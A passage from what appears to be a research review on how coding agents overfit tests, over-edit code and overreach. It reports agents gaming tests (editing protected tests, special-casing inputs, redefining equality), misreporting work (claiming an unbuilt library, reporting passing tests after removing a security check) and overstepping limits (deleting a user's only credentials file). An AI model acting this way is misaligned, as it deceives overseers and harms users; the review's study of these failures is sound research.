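| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Further patches that passed after refinement | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, passed hidden tests | 8 | 9 |
| Of these, failed hidden tests | 14 | 13 |
| All patches that passed the generated test | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

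Refinement increased the number of both correct and wrong patches that passed the generated test. Correct patches rose from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o, while wrong patches rose from 50 to 64 for Claude and from 58 to 71 for GPT-4o. Claude's net gain was only five of the 220 tasks that entered the loop, because one of the eight additional correct patches had already passed the hidden tests before refinement and two other tasks went from resolved to unresolved. The generated tests had therefore rejected at least three patches that the hidden tests accepted.

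Most of the 14 wrong patches replaced patches that were already wrong, so refinement seldom broke a correct one. The harm is that a developer now sees a passing test instead of a failing one.

Patches that passed the generated test only after refinement were also less likely to be correct than those that passed at the first attempt. The share of correct patches was 36% versus 78% for Claude and 41% versus 67% for GPT-4o. Part of the difference probably arises because the tasks that needed refinement were harder, as in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments with repeated attempts. The model could also have fitted its code to the test it was reading.

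To reduce that fitting, Ahmed and colleagues hid the test and the logs and told the model only whether its patch had passed. Claude then produced 14 patches that passed the test, 8 of them wrong, and GPT-4o produced 16, 11 of them wrong. The number of correct patches also fell, from 8 to 6 for Claude and from 9 to 5 for GPT-4o. The samples are too small for the exact rates to mean much, but a model can evidently produce a wrong patch that passes a test without reading the test.

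One of the overfitting patches was for Django's administration pages, which displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The generated test checked one small dictionary. Claude's first patch failed it. The refined patch converted the data to JSON directly and displayed the placeholder for empty values if the conversion failed. The hidden test includes a dictionary that JSON cannot represent, and passes only if Django still displays it in Python's notation. The old code would have done so, so the refined patch is a case of regression introduction.

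The issue, however, does not mention data that JSON cannot represent. Some of the patches counted as overfitting may therefore reflect reasonable readings of an incomplete request. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a method for checking SWE-bench-style benchmarks for tests that require more than the task states. On the tasks the method flagged, 61% of the patches that had failed only the evaluation tests passed once the researchers relaxed those tests. Ahmed and colleagues did not separate faulty patches from faulty tests, because that would have required reading them all. Their two models are also several generations old, so the rates should not be applied to current agents.

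### Showing the model the developers' tests

Ahmed and colleagues then ran the same loop with the developers' own tests for the issue, which are as close to perfect as the benchmark allows, in place of the generated ones. Of the 223 Claude patches that passed these tests, 13 (5.8%) failed the regression tests. Of the 194 GPT-4o patches that passed, 22 (11.3%) failed the regression tests.

These rates look much better than 25.5% and 35.9%, but they measure something narrower. The model has seen the developers' tests, so the only independent check left is the regression tests, which cover behaviour the project already had. A patch that handled only the tested examples of the issue would count as correct. The 5.8% is therefore a rate of detected regressions, and this variant could not detect incomplete fixes.

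The gain in resolved tasks was modest. According to the researchers' text, Claude's total rose from 229 to 243 of the 449 tasks, but their table lists only 210 for the same variant, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### One misreading in both patch and test

A generated test can catch a coding mistake, because the model is unlikely to make the same mistake when it writes the expected result. The test is much less likely to catch a misreading of the issue, because the model may repeat the misreading in both the test and the patch.

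As a hypothetical example, suppose an issue has two possible readings, and a model that makes no other mistakes chooses the wrong one 20% of the time. If it interprets the issue independently for the patch and for the test, both are right 64% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, and otherwise they disagree and the patch fails. About 6% of the passing patches are then wrong. If the model uses a single reading for both, every patch passes and 20% are wrong, the same as without a test.

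Agentless and e-Otter++ work separately, so they can interpret an issue differently. But both gave the same issue to the same model, which makes a shared error more likely than it would be between two people working independently. When their interpretations do differ, refinement can remove the disagreement that would have revealed the mistake. If the patch is right and the test is wrong, a model that treats the test as correct will rewrite the patch to match it. Claude mostly treated the test as correct, changing only the code in 18 of its 22 successful refinements, only the test in three, and both in one.

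Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, looked directly for errors shared by a model's patches and its tests. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the faulty functions and failing tests for 832 Defects4J bugs, and asked each model to write a patch and then more tests that would expose the bug. They ran each new test on the faulty program, the model's patched program and the developers' fixed version. In a sample of 269 tests, nine failed on the faulty program, as they should, but passed on the model's patch and failed on the developers' version, so each would have confirmed a wrong repair.

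Nine in 269 is a small share. A more common fault, found in 46 tests in the sample, was leaving out a condition needed to trigger the bug, so that the test passed on the faulty program too. However, the models in this experiment could see the developers' failing tests, which leave less room for misreading than a written issue report does. Shared errors may be more frequent when the model has only the report.

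### Patches fitted to the failing test

Cai and colleagues also measured how many of the models' patches passed the developers' test suite. When the models saw the faulty functions but no tests, between 21% and 26% passed. When they saw the failing tests and had to predict which lines those tests would execute, between 37% and 56% passed, with GPT-5 scoring highest. The suite included the tests the models had seen, so we can't tell from this increase how many more patches were correct.

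Two researchers compared 812 sampled patches with the developers' fixes and found 590 faulty. Most of the faulty patches did not compile or failed tests, but about 16% had passed every test. These figures imply that roughly 320 of the sampled patches passed every test and that about 30% of those were overfitting. That rate is far lower than the older tools' rate on Defects4J, where Martinez and colleagues judged at least 61 of 84 plausible patches incorrect. The comparison is loose because the bugs and the inspectors differ. The developers' fixes have also been public for years, so the models may have learned some of them.

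Cai and colleagues illustrate a patch fitted to the observed failure with Claude Sonnet 4.5's fix for Chart-17, a bug in JFreeChart. A function that copies a time series used a helper, `createCopy`, to copy the items from position 0 to the last one. In an empty series the last position is −1, so the copy failed. The developers replaced the function's contents with Java's standard way of copying an object, followed by a full copy of its data. Claude kept the call to `createCopy` and added a special case for an empty series, and its patch passes all the developers' tests.

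Cai and colleagues call this overfitting because the patch avoids the failure without changing how copying works. They reached this verdict by comparing the code with the developers', and they do not name an input on which the patched function goes wrong. If `createCopy` already copies other series properly, the patch is inelegant but correct. It is still the kind of edit that the theory predicts from a single failing test, though much milder than the patches from jKali, which usually delete whatever failed.

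Only 12 patches in the sample were fitted this closely to one failure. Cai and colleagues counted more partial repairs, with 52 patches that made only some of the necessary changes. One of these, for the Jackson library, corrected one of two places where a value could be missing. They also counted 14 patches that added conditions the developers' fix did not have. In one of these, for the Closure compiler, GPT-5 made a function ignore two types of expression when the developers' fix ignored only one. Both counts include patches that failed tests, but they suggest that these models omitted necessary changes more often than they added extra conditions.

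### How well generated tests judge other patches

An agent can also use its tests to choose among candidate patches. Most evaluations of generated tests measure only whether a test fails on the faulty program and passes on the developers' fix. Wu and colleagues point out that a test can meet this standard and still check just one example of what the issue requires, or depend on a detail of the developers' solution.

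SWT-Bench, a benchmark that applies this standard, gave an early indication of how well generated tests filter patches. On an agent's patches, the tests reportedly had a precision of 47.8% and a recall of 20%. Nearly half of the patches that passed the filter were correct, but the filter discarded four out of five correct patches.

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this much more thoroughly and with current models. They collected 619 tasks in ten programming languages, with an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task from many different agents. A patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmarks' official tests. An agent wrote tests for the issue without seeing any of these patches, and the researchers then ran its tests on all of them.

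| Model | Reproduced the issue | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Reproduced the issue and judged every patch rightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in the last column, although its lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant. The standard is strict because a set of tests must judge all of about 133 patches correctly on each task. Tests that judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, would meet it on only 26% of tasks. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks whose issues most agents could easily reproduce.

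The middle columns are more informative for filtering patches. If half of an agent's candidates were correct, filtering them with GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would raise that share to at least 81%, going by the average rates, but would also discard half of the correct patches. This is a better filter than the one SWT-Bench's figures describe, though both discard many correct patches.

One task shows how a test can be both too weak and too strict. The web server Caddy failed to start if its configuration gave several default network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test reproduced the bug and accepted the developers' fix. But unlike the official tests, it did not check the order of the addresses, and it required an error if the setting was empty. The test rejected 66% of the wrong patches and accepted 49% of the correct ones. The issue does not mention address order or empty settings, so some of these apparent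 errors are differences between the two sets of tests over what the software should do.

In other recent benchmarks, agents also wrote tests that missed faults or were too strict. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote complete test suites from written specifications, and the best agent's suites caught only 55% of planted faults. The same agents could use those specifications to write programs that passed up to 93% of the reference tests, so they had mostly understood the specifications. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), none of four agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of 291 tasks. Their false alarms came from checks that asserted more than the specification required.

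Generated tests are probably less reliable inside an agent than on SWEPatchTest. The patches in SWEPatchTest come from many different models, whereas an agent uses its tests to check its own patches, and the two may share mistakes. But training can improve the tests. When Lu and colleagues trained a smaller model on examples selected for telling correct patches from wrong ones, its score in the last column roughly tripled, and it also became better at repair.

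### A library that the tests did not need

A test suite can be accurate and still leave out part of the assignment. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework, as a library of reusable components. Their 222 tests of the table's behaviour could run only on a demonstration page that displayed the table.

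The researchers ran the agent 18 times, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, it could run the tests any number of times and see which failed, but could not read their code. For each run, they checked whether four functions, such as sorting and column resizing, worked through the library or only through code in the demonstration page.

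Without access to the tests, the agent delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. With access, it passed 221 or 222 in every run except one, in which it never ran the suite and passed 161. But in seven of these twelve runs, at least one of the four functions worked only in the demonstration page. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent produced no library but reported that it had implemented the table's components. When the researchers disabled the library's resizing code from another run, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demonstration page had its own copy.

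The tests were correct in everything they checked, and the agent did not tamper with them. It passed them but left undone something that the instructions requested and the tests could not detect, which is underreach. The wording of the instructions may have mattered. Claude kept all four functions in the library in all three runs where the prompt described the tests as an aid and not the goal, but in only one of three runs where the prompt omitted this warning. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library under both prompts. With one task and three runs per condition, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

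### Tests that contradict the instruction

A patch that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may be an honest mistake. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore warns against treating this pattern alone as evidence of reward hacking, in which a model exploits how its work is scored instead of doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed most of the ambiguity by changing the tests so that a correct solution could not pass.

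The researchers modified the tests for programming exercises in LiveCodeBench and tasks in SWE-bench. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected result of one test so that, for instance, a function that should return 2 had to return 3. In the "conflicting" version, they added an assertion that contradicted an existing one. The models could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each. The main prompt included instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description.

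Models often passed the tests anyway. GPT-5 passed on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed on 50% of the conflicting ones. Passing was much rarer on the short exercises, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote special cases for the tested inputs, redefined equality so that any comparison succeeded, or counted calls to a function so that it could return two different results for the same input.

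These rates depended heavily on the conditions:

- On the conflicting exercises, the strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the difference was only between 66% and 54%.
- When models could end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate on those SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
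- Hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero, but the models then also solved fewer of the original tasks.

Zhong and colleagues treat every pass as a violation of the instructions, which is slightly too strong. One altered test requires an error message to match two different names. A message that mentions both would pass, and it is debatable whether that violates the instructions. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) built a similar set of 349 SWE-bench tasks and found that 51 of the altered tests concerned behaviour the issue never specified, so an agent that follows one of those tests has not clearly violated its instructions.

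Other cases are clear-cut. One of Biyani and Dvijotham's tasks asked for a change to Django's login sessions and explicitly required the code to reset the session's identifier, which protects users against session hijacking. The altered test could not pass with this protection in place. The agent removed the protection and reported that all tests passed. GenProg's patch for libtiff also removed a security check to satisfy a test, but GenProg had no instruction to keep it.

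Agents may not always notice when the description and tests conflict. Biyani and Dvijotham asked GPT-5.6 Sol directly whether the two were compatible, and the majority of its five answers missed the contradiction in 39.8% of the tasks. This could explain some of the passes in which the agent wrote the code that the test required, but it cannot excuse an agent that edits a test it was told to leave alone.

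There is less evidence on current models than on those of 2025. Biyani and Dvijotham give a headline rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench tasks, but prompts and test access affect these rates so much that this is not evidence of an increase over GPT-5's 76%. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out that a test for a grading program was wrong, refused repeated requests for a workaround, and delivered correct code with one test failing. A single conversation cannot establish a rate, and people were pressing the model on this point, whereas the agents in ImpossibleBench worked alone.

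## From overfitting to overreach: predictions and how they have fared

The repair literature explains how a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. Applying that explanation to agents that do more or less than they were asked requires several further inferences, some better supported than others.

### The argument in steps

Someone who asks for a change to a program wants many things: the bug fixed, every other feature intact, no new security hole, and perhaps a change short enough to review. Tests check some of these. A written request covers others but leaves most out, because people seldom list everything that should stay as it is.

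Revising a patch until its tests pass selects for the behaviour the tests check. Training a model to pass tests does the same on a larger scale. Neither process selects for or against behaviour that no test checks, so that behaviour depends on other factors, such as the edits a tool can make or the habits a model has learned.

A passing patch can therefore leave out wanted work. In a repair tool this is incomplete fixing, and in an agent it is underreach if the instruction asked for the work. It can also damage or remove something that nobody mentioned. This is regression introduction in a repair tool and may be overreach in an agent.

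The argument does not predict how often this happens. As an invented example, suppose a program has 100 features that no test checks, and a candidate patch has a 99% chance of leaving each one intact, independently of the others and of the test results. A patch that passes the tests then has only a 37% chance of leaving all 100 intact. If a more careful generator raises the chance for each feature to 99.9%, the chance for all 100 is 90%. Rejecting patches that fail the tests changes neither result.

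The step to overreach is the weakest. Selection by tests explains why nothing stops an agent from making extra changes, but not why it would make them. One plausible but unproven reason is that extra code seldom makes a test fail and sometimes makes one pass, so a model trained on test results may learn to add checks and fallbacks just in case.

Several works contain parts of the argument. Ma and colleagues come closest, concluding from their data-table experiment that agents deliver what people check rather than what people request. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) relates unnecessary edits by language models to the older distinction between plausible patches and correct or reviewable ones. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists code fitted to visible tests as a form of reward hacking. By contrast, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats reward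 hacking as separate from the out-of-scope actions it measures. None of these works makes the full argument from overfitting in repair tools to overreach by agents, so the link is mainly an inference.

### Unrequested changes inside a patch

Over-editing, or changing more code than the task needs, is the easiest kind of overreach to measure, although not every unnecessary edit goes beyond the instruction. Zhu and colleagues measured it on 400 short Python functions. They planted one or two small bugs in each function, so they knew the smallest fix, and asked models to repair it. For each repair that passed the tests, they computed

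excess = d(model's version, buggy version) − d(correct version, buggy version).

Here d is the smallest number of code tokens (names, numbers and symbols) that must change to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version.

One function had an off-by-one error that needed a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 that validate the input, convert data types and resample a curve. Both fixes pass the same five tests. The researchers reviewed 100 passing repairs with many extra edits. Among the cases they could decide, the extra edits were unnecessary in 82%, and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

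Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess was 0.195. It fell to 0.131 when the prompt also told the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, and the share of repairs that passed rose by 2.3 percentage points. The original prompt asked the models to "fix and complete" the function, which may have encouraged additions and so explain part of this effect.

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) looked at whole repositories, comparing the successful patches of 28 systems on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' patches. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers, and the median system changed 122% more. Systems whose prompts asked for minimal changes did no better than those without the instruction. But these were different systems, so Zhu and colleagues' comparison of the same models with and without the instruction is better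 evidence of its effect.

A large patch may contain nothing unnecessary, so *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) tested whether each part of a patch was needed. The study used 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with 18 models. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages.

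The researchers split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. A block was needed if undoing it made a test fail. Each patch then received a score:

necessity = needed code blocks / all code blocks.

In their illustration, a function should return nothing for an empty date but raises an error instead. An agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, a type check, a renamed variable and a line that logs debugging information. Only undoing the fix makes the test fail, so the score is 1/4.

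This rule has the usual weakness of tests, since a block that is unnecessary for passing them may still do something the developers want. Goel and colleagues therefore graded the developers' patches too, and found that 33% of the developers' code blocks on SWE-bench Verified were unnecessary for passing the tests. For most of the blocks that were unnecessary by this measure, a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote short scripts that call the changed code. The researchers ran these scripts on the full patch, the patch without the block and the developers' version, which let them try two rules that were more lenient.

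| A code block counts as needed if undoing it… | Agents' average score | Developers' average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a task test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 points |
| makes a task test fail, or removes behaviour that the developers' version also has | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 points |
| makes a task test fail, or changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 points |

Whether agents over-edit more than developers therefore depends on the rule for deciding which code is needed. Under the rule that uses only the task tests, 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, and only three, all versions of Gemini Flash, clearly left more. Under the rule that also uses the developers' version, 12 models left more and none left less. But this second rule favours the developers, because any block of theirs that changes behaviour matches their own version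 by definition, while an agent's block has to match a patch that the agent never saw.

The averages also understate the amount of unneeded code, because a patch with a single code block always scores 100%, and half of the developers' patches have only one. In patches with at least two blocks, about 75% of the agents' blocks and 73% of the developers' were needed to pass the task tests. On DeepSWE, the averages for all patches were 79.7% for agents and 78.5% for developers. By this test, agents do not clearly over-edit more than developers do.

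The scripts also give a more direct count of unrequested changes. They examined 3,559 of the agents' blocks that the task tests did not need:

- 35% changed the program's behaviour as the developers' patch did.
- 45% changed it in a way that the developers' patch did not.
- 11% had no effect that the scripts could detect.
- The rest gave mixed results or matched neither version.

The 45% come to 1,586 blocks, about a tenth of all code blocks in the agents' SWE-bench patches. This is probably the best available estimate of overreach inside accepted patches. But it treats the developers' patch as the limit of the request, so it also counts code an agent wrote for a case that the issue mentioned and the developers forgot.

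### Why one comparison found twice as many changes

In Goel and colleagues' study, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, which agrees with Luo and colleagues' result. But 61% of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified were in test files and 13% were in documentation. In code alone, the median model changed 14% fewer lines than the developers. SWE-bench stores the developers' tests separately from their fix, so a count of all changed lines includes the tests an agent wrote but not the ones the developers wrote.

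Test edits cannot fully explain Luo and colleagues' finding. Two of the systems they studied, Trae and Lingxi, edited no tests in their successful patches but still changed 98% and 82% more lines than the developers did.

Some of the remaining difference may come from how the two teams calculated their figures. Luo and colleagues averaged the ratios for individual tasks, which gives a lot of weight to tasks with tiny fixes. Suppose an agent changes 10 lines where the developers changed 2, and 50 lines where they changed 100. The average ratio is 2.75, although the agent changed 60 lines in total and the developers changed 102. For code, Goel and colleagues divided the totals. Their models are also newer, and all of them ran in the same agent.

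### Where the unneeded code comes from

On SWE-bench Verified, 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks came from steps in which the agent wrote its intended fix, and another 11% came from later revisions of the fix. Abandoned experiments and debugging statements would be easy for an agent to clean up, but exploring and debugging steps produced only 154 of the blocks. A language model labelled the steps, and a second model agreed with 84% of a sample of its labels, but no person checked them.

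The amount of unneeded code depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each resolved about 81% of the SWE-bench tasks, but Claude left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. The agent software made little difference. The average scores of Copilot's patches and of patches the same models wrote in other agents differed by less than two points.

Better models did not leave less unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, a model's success rate was almost unrelated to its necessity score. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to have lower necessity scores (rank correlation −0.59). This fits the argument, because an agent gets benchmark credit for solving the task regardless of what else it changed.

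When asked to justify every part of their own patches and drop what they could not justify, the models removed about a third of the unneeded code blocks. About two-thirds of the blocks they removed were unneeded, and 1.8% of the shortened patches stopped working.

### Unrequested actions outside the patch

Agents that run commands can overreach without editing any code. Qu and colleagues tested four agent products on 500 scenarios in which a harmless request gives the agent an opportunity to go too far. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a directory that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

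Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took such actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, took them in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. The rate for Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. Over-editing hardly differed between products, so the two kinds of overreach seem to need different remedies. A permission prompt can prevent a deletion, but it does little to stop the model from writing unneeded code as part of its fix.

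*SNARE* (2026) describes similar experiments, in which 19.5% of harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions. Its scenarios were built to provoke such actions, so the figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary work. The paper also points out that task-completion benchmarks count a run as successful even if the agent acted out of scope. Selecting agents by these benchmarks would therefore not discourage such actions.

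Qu and colleagues stress that the agents overstepped even though they had no score to exploit, so fitting code to tests cannot be the immediate cause of a deleted credentials file. Training on test results could still have encouraged a habit of finishing tasks whatever the consequences, but their experiment does not address how the models acquired such habits.

### How six predictions fared

If agents behave like the older repair tools, six findings about those tools should hold for agents too.

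| Prediction from program repair | Result for coding agents |
|---|---|
| Passing visible tests overstates correctness | Supported |
| Thinly tested behaviour is what gets broken | Mixed |
| Refining against the same tests raises the overfitted share | Mixed |
| Small edits are not safe edits | Supported |
| Detectors weaken on patches from new generators | Untested |
| Deletion dominates | Mixed, mostly against |

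**Visible tests.** In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, between a fifth and a third of the patches that passed a generated test failed hidden ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps when agents built whole programs, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Its visible tests check one feature at a time, while its held-out tests combine features the specification already requires, as in a database query that joins two tables and then groups the result. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's scores on the held-out tests were 43 to 48 percentage points lower.

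Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, although honest mistakes also widen it. But one 2,900-line "compiler" was plainly fitted to the tests, since it looked up memorised test inputs in a table.

The audits of accepted patches could not test the prediction that agents mostly break thinly tested behaviour. Most damage in accepted patches has to be where tests are thin, because the tests would have rejected it elsewhere. Checking the prediction would require comparing how often agents break well-tested and poorly tested behaviour before anyone filters their patches.

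Goel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had patched. The task tests caught 83% of the bugs in needed blocks and 31% of those in unneeded ones. This is partly circular, since a block counts as unneeded when the task tests still pass without it. But the agents' own tests showed a similar gap, catching 73% and 31%, so unneeded code does tend to be poorly tested.

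The researchers also tried an automatic pruning procedure that undid any code block if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. Only 46% of the blocks it removed were unneeded under the rule that takes the developers' version into account, and 11% of the pruned patches no longer resolved their task. Most of the wrongly removed blocks implemented behaviour that neither set of tests exercised. Deleting whatever the tests allow therefore damages untested behaviour in agents' code, much as Kali did in older programs, but this does not establish that agents make such deletions themselves.

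Refining patches against the same tests slightly raised the share that overfitted in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, but Wu and colleagues caution that this result comes from one refinement procedure and does not show that all refinement increases overfitting. In *SpecBench*, the typical gap between visible and held-out scores grew during long searches with two search strategies but stayed flatter with a third. Goel and colleagues found that code from revisions was unneeded only slightly more often than code from the first fix (29% against 25%). The effect is in the predicted direction but small or absent in some settings.

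**Small edits.** Smith and colleagues found that removing unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches did not improve them. Luo and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the patches of four coding agents, and each agent lost between 29 and 44 resolved tasks. They then trained a smaller model to shorten patches. It reduced them from an average of 242% larger than the developers' patches to 4% larger, usually without losing resolved tasks and sometimes gaining some. The model could also repair patches that had failed, which makes the gains less surprising.

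Size is also a poor guide to which parts of a patch are out of place. Goel and colleagues tried to predict which of the agents' blocks lay outside every function the developers had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a block's size scored 0.48, and undoing the block and rerunning the tests scored 0.72. Larger changes may still contain more faults on average, as Luo and colleagues note from earlier research. The prediction is only that small size does not make a patch safe. CodeStory's short patch for SymPy, for example, skipped a check on invalid points.

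Overfitting detectors did worse on patches from PraPR than on patches from familiar repair tools, and some also did worse on patches from RepairLLaMA. Neither PraPR nor RepairLLaMA is a coding agent. Wu and colleagues advise retesting a detector tuned to small, template-based edits before relying on it for agents' multi-file patches.

**Deletion.** Most of GenProg's plausible patches amounted to a single deletion, whereas agents mostly add code. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the median system's patches added 81% more net lines than the developers' patches. In Wang and colleagues' sample of suspicious patches, added changes in behaviour were far more common than omitted ones.

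However, counting lines can miss a functional deletion. A patch can add a condition that skips a check, as the SymPy patch did, which removes behaviour while adding a line. Finding out how common this is would require inspecting agents' patches and classifying them by their effect, as Qi and colleagues did for GenProg's.

### Objections to the comparison

GenProg had only test results to go on, whereas an agent gets a request in words. This is probably the most important difference between them, and the experiments confirm that words help. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a request to preserve the original code reduced over-editing. In Qu and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't say what the user had consented to, and in none of the matching runs where it did.

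The same result points to a limit, since most requests contain no such statement. Agents can also put passing tests ahead of clear instructions. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, every run had the same written demand for reusable components, but GPT-5.5 usually bypassed the library when it could run the tests. Claude did better, but it too neglected what the tests did not check. All three of its runs without the tests included its own unit tests and the file needed to publish the library, while none of its six runs with the tests included either.

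Another objection is that language models have learned from a vast number of human fixes, so their behaviour where no test applies is far from random and a much larger share of their passing patches is correct. This lowers the rate of damage, but it does not guarantee progress on qualities that nobody requests or measures. Sun and colleagues, whose prompt asked only for a repair, found no consistent gain in code quality from older to newer models. Differences in processor time were small and inconsistent, and the newer models' code used slightly more memory. Training aimed at restraint can work. After Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model minimal editing, its average excess was only 0.050 on kinds of bugs that it had not trained on.

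GenProg's limited edits are a reason not to expect agents to make its particular mistakes. It could take new code only from the program it was repairing, as Xuan and colleagues note, so deleting code was often the easiest way to pass the tests. GenProg's frequent deletions are therefore the finding least likely to carry over to agents. The problem of selection does not depend on any one kind of edit, and Long and Rinard's experiments suggest that a wider choice of edits can make it worse. An agent has a far wider choice than any classical tool, though it also has much better judgment about which edits to try.

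Some overreach has nothing to do with overfitting, as when an agent fixes a bug correctly but also renames variables. Evidence about wrong patches cannot predict how often this happens, and stronger tests would not prevent it, because the program still works. The argument from overfitting applies to these cases only in the broad sense that requiring a patch to pass tests does not discourage unneeded changes.

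Unrequested work can also be welcome. When Goel and colleagues planted bugs, tests that the agents had added or strengthened caught 23% of those that the task tests missed. Many maintainers would be glad to have those tests, even if they weren't requested in the issue.

The last objection concerns intent. Programs much simpler than coding agents have also satisfied tests without doing the work, though people readily call it cheating when an agent does it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes GenProg's attempt to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as ordered. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One evolved program deleted the files, after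 which many programs received perfect scores.

Random changes and a scoring rule produced both results without any plan. Deleting a file or writing a special case for a test therefore does not by itself show that an agent meant to evade the task. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as what the agent wrote while it worked. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 committed to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" and later declared the library complete. These statements are much stronger evidence of intent than the finished code, although a model's account of its reasoning may leave out some of what led to its actions.
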